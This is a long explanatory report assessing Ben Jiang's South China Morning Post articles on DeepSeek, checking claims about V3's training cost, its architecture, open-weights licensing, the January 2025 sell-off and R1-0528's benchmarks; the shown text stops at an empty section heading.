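# Ben Jiang's South China Morning Post coverage of DeepSeek and its model releases

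## Who is Ben Jiang, and what did he report about DeepSeek?

Ben Jiang is a Beijing-based technology reporter for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Since January 2025 he has written or co-written at least ten SCMP articles on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models and lets anyone download them. The earliest appeared in the first days of that month, about a week after DeepSeek released its V3 model. Later in January, a second model, R1, triggered a sell-off in American technology shares and made the company famous.

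According to his short SCMP biography, Jiang focuses on emerging start-ups and previously worked for KrASIA and TechNode, two English-language outlets that cover Chinese technology. He seems to have started covering the field more than a decade ago. TechNode published Jiang's *Infographic China tech 2013 year in review* (2014) in January of that year, and the author's note under the post ("Listener of startups, writer on tech") is consistent with his being the same person.

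DeepSeek is a small part of what Jiang covers. SCMP's feed of his work from 27 January to 16 April 2026 contains 50 articles, some of them co-written, and only four are mainly about DeepSeek. The others cover subjects including JD.com's losses, Baidu robotaxis that stopped in traffic in Wuhan, an American ban on foreign-made routers and the Chinese craze for an AI agent called OpenClaw. He is a general technology reporter who writes quick news reports rather than technical audits. Most of his DeepSeek articles are short, with SCMP putting the reading time of several at two or three minutes, and they typically start from a new DeepSeek release or announcement.

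The e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba owns SCMP, according to the newspaper's own May 2024 report on AI prices, Le's *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market*. Alibaba also makes Qwen, a family of models that competes directly with DeepSeek's, so a reader might expect SCMP's coverage to favour Qwen. In May 2025, however, SCMP ran Jiang's report on an upgrade to R1 under a headline that described DeepSeek as surpassing Alibaba, which is not what one would expect from a newspaper protecting its owner. In January 2026 he reported that DeepSeek had put a small Qwen model inside one of its own systems. That detail flatters Alibaba, but he took it from DeepSeek's research paper. Two articles are far too few to rule out a bias.

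### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was born in 1985 and studied information engineering at Zhejiang University. In 2015 he founded High-Flyer Quant, a fund that trades with machine-learning models. The fund's assets passed 10 billion yuan (US$1.4 billion) by 2019 and briefly exceeded 100 billion yuan in 2021, according to The Korea Times' *How tech start-up DeepSeek emerged as unlikely game changer* (2025), a reprint of an SCMP explainer. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would set up an independent organisation to research artificial general intelligence, meaning software with humanlike intelligence across many tasks. Liang founded DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, later that year.

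High-Flyer's money set DeepSeek apart from other Chinese AI start-ups. Six of them together raised at least 20 billion yuan from investors in 2024, according to the explainer, while Liang raised nothing. In July 2024 he told the journalist Lily Yu, whose interview the newsletter ChinaTalk later translated, that DeepSeek had no financing plans in the short term. He said the problem was the American bans on shipping advanced chips to China and had never been money. In *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Jiang (2026) reported in June 2026 on a large funding round that Liang had decided to lead himself. "Financed by High-Flyer" is therefore a fair description of DeepSeek when it built V2, V3 and R1, but an incomplete one by mid-2026.

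Those three models matter most for Jiang's coverage. DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, "with little fanfare" (Sun and Zhang, 2025), on 20 January 2025. All three are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Training adjusts a vast number of values inside the model, called parameters or weights. V2 has 236 billion parameters and V3 has 671 billion. More parameters allow a model to capture more complicated patterns in its training text, but also tend to make it more expensive to train and run.

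DeepSeek publishes the parameters, or weights, of these models, so other people can run and modify them on their own machines. The exact term for this is "open weights", but Jiang's articles use the looser and more familiar "open source". *Meet DeepSeek* (Jiang and Perez, 2025) explained open source as public access to a program's source code, a definition that suits ordinary software better than an LLM. Running an LLM requires its weights as well as its code, and rebuilding it also requires the training data and training code, which may not be public.

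Unlike the other two, R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to work through a problem in written steps before giving a final answer. V3 answers more directly. Readers of news coverage can easily miss this difference because the two models came out less than four weeks apart and many reports treated them together. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok named OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as R1's nearest American counterpart and OpenAI's GPT-4o as V3's.

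### V2 and the price war of May 2024

DeepSeek's V2 model had already earned it a reputation for low prices before Jiang's first known article on the company. Developers who build products on an LLM usually pay by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens for text the customer sent in and 2 yuan per million for text the model produced. The English version of the report that gives these prices labels the two charges "computation" and "inference". At the time, Baidu, the search company, charged 120 yuan per million tokens for inference on its Wenxin 4.0 model, sixty times DeepSeek's higher rate.

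Other companies cut their prices within days. The figures below come from KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, which named V2's release as the catalyst.

| Date in 2024 | Company | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | V2 | 1 yuan in, 2 yuan out |
| 11 May | Zhipu AI | GLM-3-Turbo | 1 yuan, down from 5 |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao | 0.8 yuan |
| 21 May | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen-Long | 0.5 yuan, down from 20 |
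| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |

Baidu's move came about four hours after Alibaba's. But Lee Kai-Fu, head of the start-up 01.AI, said his company would keep charging 20 yuan for its latest model.

Liang told Yu in the interview that he had started the price war by accident. He said DeepSeek had set its price by adding a small margin to its costs, which a new model design had lowered. He gave little weight to Zhipu's price cut because it covered only an entry-level product. He considered ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the first real follower because it cut the price of its flagship model to match DeepSeek's, and the other large companies then had to respond. He believed that these companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were selling at a loss. KrASIA noted that large companies had a reason to accept thin margins or none, because a cheap model can attract customers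 to their other cloud services.

The order of events supports Liang's account of V2's role in the price cuts, and so does the size of the gap between DeepSeek's prices and Baidu's. But KrASIA's article is a translation from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, and the interview with Liang ran on a 36Kr sub-brand, so the two sources are not really independent. Prices had also been falling gradually in 2023 as training became more efficient. Le opened her SCMP report by linking Alibaba's cuts to ByteDance's launch a week earlier, which is compatible with V2 having come first. V2 seems to have turned a gradual decline into a sudden one. Liang's claim that DeepSeek made a profit at these prices is harder to assess because it rests on his word.

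Le, not Jiang, wrote that SCMP report on the price war. No article by Jiang on V2's release has been found, and his known coverage of DeepSeek begins with V3.

### The articles

These are the articles on DeepSeek that carry Jiang's byline, alone unless a co-author is named:

- Early January 2025: *Meet DeepSeek*, with Bien Perez, on the release of V3.
- 12 January 2025: Jiang, *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, a profile of Liang and his staff.
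- After 27 January 2025: Jiang, Cao and colleagues, *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*, a feature with Ann Cao, Wency Chen and Zhou Xin.
- Mid-May 2025: Jiang, *DeepSeek paper offers new details on how it used 2,048 Nvidia chips*, on a research paper about the hardware behind V3.
- Late May 2025: Jiang (2025), *China's DeepSeek closes in on US rival OpenAI, surpasses Alibaba*, on R1-0528, an upgrade to R1.
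- 27 January 2026: Jiang on DeepSeek-OCR 2, a model that reads text in images.
- 11 February 2026: Jiang on a larger context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once.
- 24 February 2026: Jiang, with Vincent Chow, on the American company Anthropic's charge that DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms had trained their models on the outputs of its Claude models.
- 30 March 2026: Jiang on an overnight outage of DeepSeek's chatbot.
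- 18 June 2026: Jiang on the funding round.

Other reports help to pin down two of the less precise dates. DeepSeek released the hardware paper on a Wednesday, probably 14 May, since TechNode's *DeepSeek reveals cost-cutting methods for V3 large model training in new paper* (2025) appeared on Friday 16 May. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek boosts AI competition with R1 model upgrade* (2025) dates the R1 upgrade to Thursday 29 May. Reuters found the new model on the developer platform Hugging Face with no official announcement or technical documentation. Jiang wrote from a statement that DeepSeek issued late that same Thursday, so he had more detail than Reuters, but all of the added detail came from the company.

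The evidence behind these articles varies a good deal. For the "young geniuses" profile, Jiang checked the names on V3's technical report against career websites and interviewed former employees. His report on the context window has weaker support, because his source for the change was the chatbot itself, which gave the new figure in several replies. Chatbots often get facts about themselves wrong, and asking one repeatedly does not amount to a second source. Jiang also described the rise from 128,000 tokens to over 1 million as "nearly tenfold", with "10-fold" in the headline, but the increase was about eightfold if the new figure was close to 1 million. The outage report is better supported, since DeepSeek's own maintenance records showed that the service was down from Sunday evening and that the company issued fixes between 1am and 9am on Monday.

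Jiang may well have written more about DeepSeek than this. The most noticeable gap is R1's original release on 20 January 2025, for which no report under his name has been found. None has been found either for the peer-reviewed R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, the subject of CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. SCMP covered V3.1, an update that DeepSeek released in August 2025, and ForkLog's *DeepSeek Unveils Updated AI Model V3.1* draws on that coverage, but who wrote SCMP's report is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether Jiang wrote the "unlikely game changer" explainer that The Korea Times reprinted on 30 January 2025. It covers much of the same ground as his profile and shares the phrase "young geniuses", but the reprint names no author, and a colleague may have reused his work.

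SCMP reserves much of this journalism for subscribers. The free page for the R1-0528 report stops after two paragraphs. Those for "Meet DeepSeek", the profile and the hardware report run longer but also break off, and the free part of the six-minute feature on China's narrative ends soon after its account of the January sell-off. The free text of the 2026 articles is little more than their opening sentences. The profile is the most accessible because The Korea Times' *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'* (2025) reprinted more of it, including a former employee's description of Liang as more like a mentor than a boss, though it also refers readers to SCMP for the rest. The free text is good evidence of what Jiang reported and how he framed it, but not of what he omitted, since a caveat missing from the opening paragraphs may well appear further down.

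## How did Jiang report DeepSeek's training costs, and do the figures hold up?

Jiang's articles give the cost of training V3 as US$5.58 million in one place and about US$6 million in another. Both are rounded from the US$5.576 million that DeepSeek published with the model. That figure is a credible estimate of what the final training run would have cost on rented chips. DeepSeek spent far more than that to develop V3, and it did not present the figure as the full development cost.

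### Where the US$5.58 million comes from

Jiang and Perez reported that DeepSeek trained V3 in around two months for US$5.58 million, using far less computing power than Meta or OpenAI. The profile of Liang's staff, as published in The Korea Times, listed the figures as two months, around 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips and "only $6 million". Jiang also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding team member at OpenAI, who called this a "joke of a budget".

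The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation behind both articles. DeepSeek counted the GPU-hours in each stage of training (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of US$2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at US$2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | US$5.328 million |
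| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | US$0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant | 5,000 | US$0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | US$5.576 million |

The "two months" figure follows from the same numbers. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to about 1,361 hours per chip, or 57 days.

The dollar figure is less certain than the GPU-hours. DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s, as Jiang later reported, so the US$2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental rate, not what DeepSeek paid. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed US$1.50 to US$3 per GPU-hour when estimating the cost of other Chinese companies' models. At those rates, V3's GPU-hours would cost US$4.2 million to US$8.4 million.

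DeepSeek stated in the report that the total covers only V3's "official training". It leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see what that part contributes. A count of GPU-hours also excludes salaries. The table has no line for the cost of building the R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used in post-training to teach V3 to reason better.

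Neither article mentions these exclusions in its free text, and "Meet DeepSeek" makes the broader claim near the top that DeepSeek developed V3 "at a fraction of the capital outlay" of other companies. Capital outlay would normally include buying the chips, which an estimate based on hourly rent doesn't measure. Many other people also read the figure too broadly. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first warned that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a note that this mostly referred to the public reaction, because DeepSeek had spelled out the exclusions itself.

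Some critics went further and suspected DeepSeek of understating even the final run. The research group Epoch AI tested this soon after R1's release. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* used a standard rule of thumb, under which training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI compared the computation needed to train V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, with what 2,048 H800s could do at full speed in 55 days. DeepSeek would have needed only about 23% of that capacity, an unspectacular rate. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design, and attributed the inefficiency largely to the time chips spend sending data to one another.

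This is a good check on whether DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but it doesn't verify all of them. Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published model, while the amount of training text and the GPU-hours are known only from DeepSeek's own reports.

### The comparison with American companies

Jiang and Perez's comparison with Meta is easy to check because Meta published the GPU-hours for its Llama 3.1 405B model. Simon Willison compared the two models on his weblog. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek, to train on a similar amount of text (15 trillion tokens). At US$2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about US$62 million, so the claim about Meta is right by a wide margin.

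OpenAI did not publish GPU-hours for GPT-4o, so that half of the comparison is harder to check. In an essay reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that another American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost "a few $10M's to train". He denied that DeepSeek had done for US$6 million what cost American companies billions. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's advantage, but even by his figure V3 was several times cheaper to train.

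The "billions" in such comparisons usually refer to a company's total spending, which covers much more than one training run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about US$5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the stock market. If V3's final run made up a similar share at DeepSeek, the company's research computing would have cost roughly US$25 million to US$58 million. This range is only a rough guide, because three companies are a small sample and the shares cover all the models each one released over about a year, while DeepSeek released others besides V3.

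Estimates of DeepSeek's equipment run much higher. The best-known ones appeared in *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the consultancy SemiAnalysis in January 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The H100 has the same computing power as the H800 but exchanges data with other chips faster. Patel and colleagues also mentioned orders for many more H20s, the only version still available to Chinese companies at the time. They estimated the capital cost of the servers at US$1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at US$944 million.

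These numbers deserve caution. Patel and colleagues referred readers to the firm's own model for the detailed analysis, and they were "confident" only that hardware spending had passed US$500 million, less than a third of their headline estimate. High-Flyer also shares the chips and uses some of them for trading. Epoch AI's analysis covers only the training cluster, so it doesn't provide an alternative count.

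Even if the SemiAnalysis estimates are correct, they do not contradict DeepSeek's figure. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of the estimated 50,000, and DeepSeek used them for under two months. Patel and colleagues compared treating the US$6 million as the whole cost to mistaking one item in a product's bill of materials for the cost of the product. The comparison is fair, though they were slightly wrong to call the sum the cost of pre-training alone, which was US$5.328 million.

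### How the design saves computing and memory

The profile credited V3's low cost to "new training architectures and techniques" and named two of them, DeepSeekMoE and multi-head latent attention (MLA). DeepSeekMoE accounts for most of the saving in training. It is DeepSeek's version of a mixture of experts (MoE), a design that uses only some of the model's sub-networks for each piece of text.

An LLM processes text through a stack of layers. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token passes through all the parameters in each layer. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced one large sub-network with 256 small ones, called experts, plus a shared expert that handles every token. Each token then goes through these steps:

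1. The layer scores the token against each expert. The token is a list of numbers, *u*, and each expert has a learned list, *e*. The score is sigmoid(*u · e*), a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the two lists match more closely.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives eight weights that add up to 1.
4. The eight experts and the shared expert process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, with the eight weighted as in step 3, and adds the result to *u*.

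The model doesn't run the other 248 experts on that token. This reduces computation, but the whole model still has to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

The selection can also go wrong if a few experts receive most of the tokens while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly adjusts each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. The adjustment affects which experts the layer selects but not how much weight their outputs receive.

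*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the hardware paper that Jiang covered in May 2025, compares DeepSeek's models with two dense models. The last column concerns multi-head latent attention (MLA).

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training operations per token | Memory per token of earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 155 billion | not given |
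| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

V3 is nearly three times the size of V2 but needs only about 1.6 times as much computing per token. The figures in the table also account for most of the gap with Meta, since Llama uses about 11 times as many parameters per token as V3, and Meta used about 11 times as many GPU-hours on a similar amount of text. Zhao and colleagues claimed that MoE models match dense ones with "an order of magnitude" less computing. That is true compared with Llama, but the reduction compared with Qwen is only a little over a third.

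MLA mainly makes the model cheaper to run. When an LLM writes a reply, it refers to every earlier token in the conversation. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers for each of those tokens: keys, which it uses to calculate how relevant the token is, and values, which carry the token's content. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation and can fill a chip's memory.

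V3 stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values. It multiplies the token's numbers by a learned matrix to produce one much shorter list, and keeps only that list and a small extra key that records the token's position. Other learned matrices can recover the keys and values from the list. At V3's maximum length of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 9 gigabytes, whereas Llama's would take up about 66 gigabytes for the same length.

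MLA accounts for only part of that difference, because the models also differ in size and number of layers. Patel and colleagues put MLA's reduction in cache size at about 93.3% compared with standard attention. The table's figures work out to reductions of 79% against Qwen and 86% against Llama, both of which already use another method to shrink the cache. Epoch AI noted that MLA also adds arithmetic, which becomes a major part of the work once a text passes about 5,000 tokens.

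The profile gave MLA too much credit for the US$6 million training cost. In its technical report, DeepSeek said it used MLA for "efficient inference", or running the model, and DeepSeekMoE for cheap training. MLA also saves some memory during training, so the profile was imprecise rather than wrong. MLA matters more for the low prices DeepSeek charged from V2 onwards.

### Jiang's report on the hardware paper

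In his report on the paper by Zhao, Liang and colleagues, Jiang turned from V3's cost to the engineering behind it. He gave the exact number of chips, 2,048, and explained DeepSeek's main argument that it had trained V3 cheaply by designing the model and the hardware set-up together, with the limits of its chips in mind. He listed better use of memory and faster communication between chips among the results.

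That was a useful addition because it explained the "fewer resources". The point about communication matters especially for an MoE model, whose experts sit on different chips and must exchange data constantly. Zhao and colleagues also described a cheaper network layout and training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

The article overstated the paper's novelty. Jiang wrote that the paper revealed "in detail for the first time" how DeepSeek had built the system, but DeepSeek had published the design, training method and GPU-hours in its technical report almost five months earlier. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to repeat those details, which the earlier report had "extensively documented". They mostly added a comparison with other models, an account of how hardware limits had shaped V3, and suggestions for future chips.

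The free text also doesn't explain why MoE lowers computing costs. Jiang defined it as dividing a model into experts that each focus on part of the input and work together, so a reader could think all the experts run at once. TechNode, reporting on the same paper, included the missing fact that V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. It also gave the 70 KB memory figure.

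### R1 and the US$294,000

DeepSeek did not disclose what R1 had cost until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, described R1 in the journal *Nature*. The supplement to Guo and colleagues' paper puts the cost at US$294,000, again at US$2 per GPU-hour:

- 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers.
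- 5,000 GPU-hours for creating the example answers that DeepSeek used in a later stage of training.
- 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 itself.

DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. That comes to roughly 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours, which matches the reported figures.

The US$294,000 leaves out most of the cost of making R1, because Guo and colleagues built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. Adding V3's cost brings the total to about US$5.9 million, of which the work specific to R1 accounts for only 5%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made this clear, but CTV News's headline, "just US$294,000 to train", did not. The total still omits preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

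Epoch AI guessed in January that the additional training had cost about US$1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later disclosed, but warned that it had to assume how many answers DeepSeek generated at each step. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had withheld details of R1's computing because they would reveal that it had more chips than it admitted. The disclosure of a 512-chip run does not support that suspicion, though it also comes from DeepSeek.

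### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

DeepSeek's low training cost would be less impressive if the company had relied on models that OpenAI spent much more to build. According to Scientific American, media reports in January 2025 suggested OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, can give a model new abilities with less computing. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

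DeepSeek told the referees during the *Nature* peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the supplement, it said V3-Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It conceded that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the model may have picked up knowledge from OpenAI indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such material in the final phase of pre-training.

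Two outside researchers found the reply fairly persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

The replications are the better evidence because they do not depend on DeepSeek's honesty. But they can only show that DeepSeek did not need to distil OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that could show whether it did. Its denial is also fairly narrow. DeepSeek denies copying reasoning examples or deliberately adding OpenAI's text to V3-Base's data, but allows that some got in through the web. Deliberate copying of OpenAI's reasoning now looks unlikely to explain R1's low cost. DeepSeek probably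 benefited indirectly from OpenAI's work, but nobody has estimated how much that saved.

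## What did the articles say about DeepSeek's open models and the response to them?

Jiang's articles called DeepSeek's models open source, which was only partly true of V3 in January 2025. Anyone could download the model, but DeepSeek banned some uses of it and did not release the training data. It dropped the bans with R1 later that month but still withheld the data. Jiang and his co-authors reported praise from the American AI industry, a fall in technology shares and a new confidence in China. Other news organisations' reports broadly agree with theirs.

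### "Meet DeepSeek" and the meaning of open source

The news in "Meet DeepSeek" was praise from Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at Nvidia. Jiang and Perez opened with his post on X from New Year's Day 2025, in which he called DeepSeek "the biggest dark horse" in open-source LLMs and wrote that V3 showed how a shortage of resources forces developers to reinvent themselves. Fan knew the field well, but he also worked for the company that made DeepSeek's chips.

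Jiang and Perez defined open source by access to source code, and wrote that it lets outside developers modify or share a program's design and "fix broken links or scale up its capabilities". V3 literally met that definition, because DeepSeek published its code under the MIT License, which lets people do almost anything with software if they keep the copyright notice. But V3's value was in its weights, and the code mainly loads and runs them.

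DeepSeek put the weights under a different licence, which it uploaded with V3 on 26 December (DeepSeek, 2024). The licence, dated October 2023, let people copy, modify and share the model free of charge, including for commercial purposes, but banned some uses (DeepSeek, 2023). For example, people could not use V3 for any military purpose or for fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. They had to impose the same bans on anyone who received the model or a derivative from them, and DeepSeek counted models distilled from V3 as derivatives. It also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious way to do this to a copy on someone else's computer.

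The ScanCode licence database classifies this text as "source-available". The usual definition of open source, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, does not allow developers to restrict what people use the software for.

DeepSeek dropped the bans with R1. DeepSeek (2025) announced that the code and weights were under the MIT License and told developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also allowed customers to train other models on the outputs of its paid service. In March, SiliconANGLE (2025) noticed that an update to V3 had switched to the MIT License, and DeepSeek (2025) confirmed the change the next day.

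| Model | Release | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek's own, with banned uses |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | MIT |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | MIT |
| R1-0528 | 29 May 2025 | MIT |

None of these releases included the training data. V3's first licence explicitly excludes the data, and DeepSeek has published neither it nor the full training code. The Open Source Initiative has a separate definition of open-source AI, which calls for the training code and detailed information about the data as well as the weights. A post titled *DeepSeek-R1* on its forum pointed out that the MIT License alone does not mean R1 meets that definition. DeepSeek itself described R1 as "fully open-source", and Jiang, like many other reporters, followed the company's usage.

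### What people can do with the weights

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without involving DeepSeek or sending it any text. V3 needs powerful hardware, however. DeepSeek's instructions include an example that spreads the model over two machines with eight graphics processors each, and they list software for AMD and Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's. The files for the March update total 641 gigabytes, according to Willison, although a compressed version ran on a Mac that cost US$9,499.

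People can also train the model further on their own examples, or use its answers to train a smaller one. They can test it independently by running the weights on their own machines, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-5. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025.

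Weights are much harder to inspect than source code, however. A programmer fixing a bug in ordinary software can look for the faulty line and correct it. V3 consists of 671 billion numbers, with no equivalent line to correct, so developers usually change its behaviour by training it further and checking whether that worked. They also can't search its training text for material such as copyrighted books, test questions or answers copied from ChatGPT. The comparison with source code in "Meet DeepSeek" therefore overstates how much outsiders can examine and repair.

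### The feature on China's narrative

Jiang's feature with three SCMP colleagues turned from developers to investors, beginning with Liang. They wrote that in 2022 he gave 138 million yuan (US$19 million) to Chinese charities under the name "an ordinary little pig", which reportedly hid his identity. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was under pressure from regulators at the time. That January, it had publicly denied that its trading had caused a plunge in Chinese shares. A Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral also describes a struggling fund, whose assets shrank by more than a third from their peak.

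Jiang and colleagues used the denial to set up the irony that, three years later, a company that grew out of High-Flyer did shake the American stock market. It is a good opening, though they twice called the fund's business "quantum trading". They meant quantitative trading, which relies on mathematical models, not quantum physics.

They reported that the sell-off on 27 January 2025 wiped out nearly US$1 trillion in technology stocks, including US$600 billion from Nvidia. The Bloomberg story gave a total of "close to $1-trillion" for Nvidia and its peers across the United States and Europe. *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (Gordon, 2025), published in Fortune, attributed a US$1 trillion loss to American markets alone. The sources agree on the approximate size of the loss but not on which shares it covers. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% that day and its market value by roughly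 US$590 billion, so the US$600 billion figure is slightly rounded up.

Shares in companies that sell AI hardware did much worse than shares in some of the companies that buy it, so "tech stocks" is a little too broad. Investors worried that developers who needed fewer chips would order fewer. The buyers, however, might save on budgets that ran to US$65 billion or more a year at some companies. Meta and Microsoft opened lower, but by less than Nvidia, and Meta ended the day higher, according to an explainer Fortune (2025) published during the sell-off. Shares in Chinese companies linked to DeepSeek, such as iFlytek, rose.

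Jiang and colleagues wrote that R1's release triggered the sell-off. But R1 had been out for a week by that Monday, so its release alone doesn't explain why investors sold then. The Bloomberg story cited the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's technology and app, which fits the timing better.

The feature also claimed, in the summary under its headline, that DeepSeek "is changing how China sees its role in the industry". Decent evidence supports this. In *DeepSeek*, Wang and da Silva reported for the BBC that Chinese users had mocked Baidu's chatbot Ernie and dismissed those from Tencent and ByteDance as followers of ChatGPT. The mood was very different after R1. ChinaTalk collected reactions that included China Daily's "historical moment" and a comment by Feng Ji, founder of the studio behind the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, that DeepSeek's achievement "shapes our national destiny". ThePrint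 quoted a Chinese fund manager as saying that DeepSeek's popularity had eased worries at home and raised confidence.

State media, executives and fund managers all had reasons to celebrate, so these quotations are weak evidence of what people across China thought. The actions of companies and officials are stronger evidence. Jia reported in *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT*, published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that rival developers "rushed to open source their work" within two weeks of R1's debut. In February, Liang joined the heads of much older companies at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. At the very least, DeepSeek had changed how Chinese companies released their models and how much attention the government paid to a start-up.

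### The R1-0528 upgrade

The headline of Jiang's late May report on R1-0528 said that DeepSeek "closes in on" OpenAI and "surpasses Alibaba", SCMP's owner. The summary below it attributed these claims to "benchmark results cited by DeepSeek", and in the article Jiang wrote that DeepSeek said the model had "matched" top competitors, including OpenAI and Google.

The headline's "closes in on" was more cautious than the text's "matched". In the description it published with the model, DeepSeek said R1-0528's overall performance was "approaching" that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline paraphrased that fairly. "Matched" overstates it, although DeepSeek may have used stronger wording in the statement that Jiang used.

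Independent scores support the headline on both counts. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R1 model closes the gap with OpenAI and Google* gives these results from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into a single index:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 70 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68 |
| OpenAI o1 | 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January) | 60 |

Artificial Analysis also placed R1-0528 ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3. Reuters reported that the model ranked ahead of Qwen3 and just behind OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from researchers at three American universities.

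These rankings don't account for the extra tokens the upgraded R1 uses. DeepSeek kept the same architecture and trained the model to reason for longer. On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, its accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%, while its average token use per question nearly doubled, from 12,000 to 23,000. It used 40% more tokens across Artificial Analysis's whole evaluation. Users who pay by the token or wait for an answer would notice the difference. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, also fell slightly, from 30.1% to 27.8%.

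The phrase "surpasses Alibaba" also leaves out that DeepSeek was building on Alibaba's open weights. Alongside R1-0528, DeepSeek released a small model made by training Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on R1-0528's written reasoning. DeepSeek said this raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 by ten points, to 86%.

### Whose reactions the articles carried

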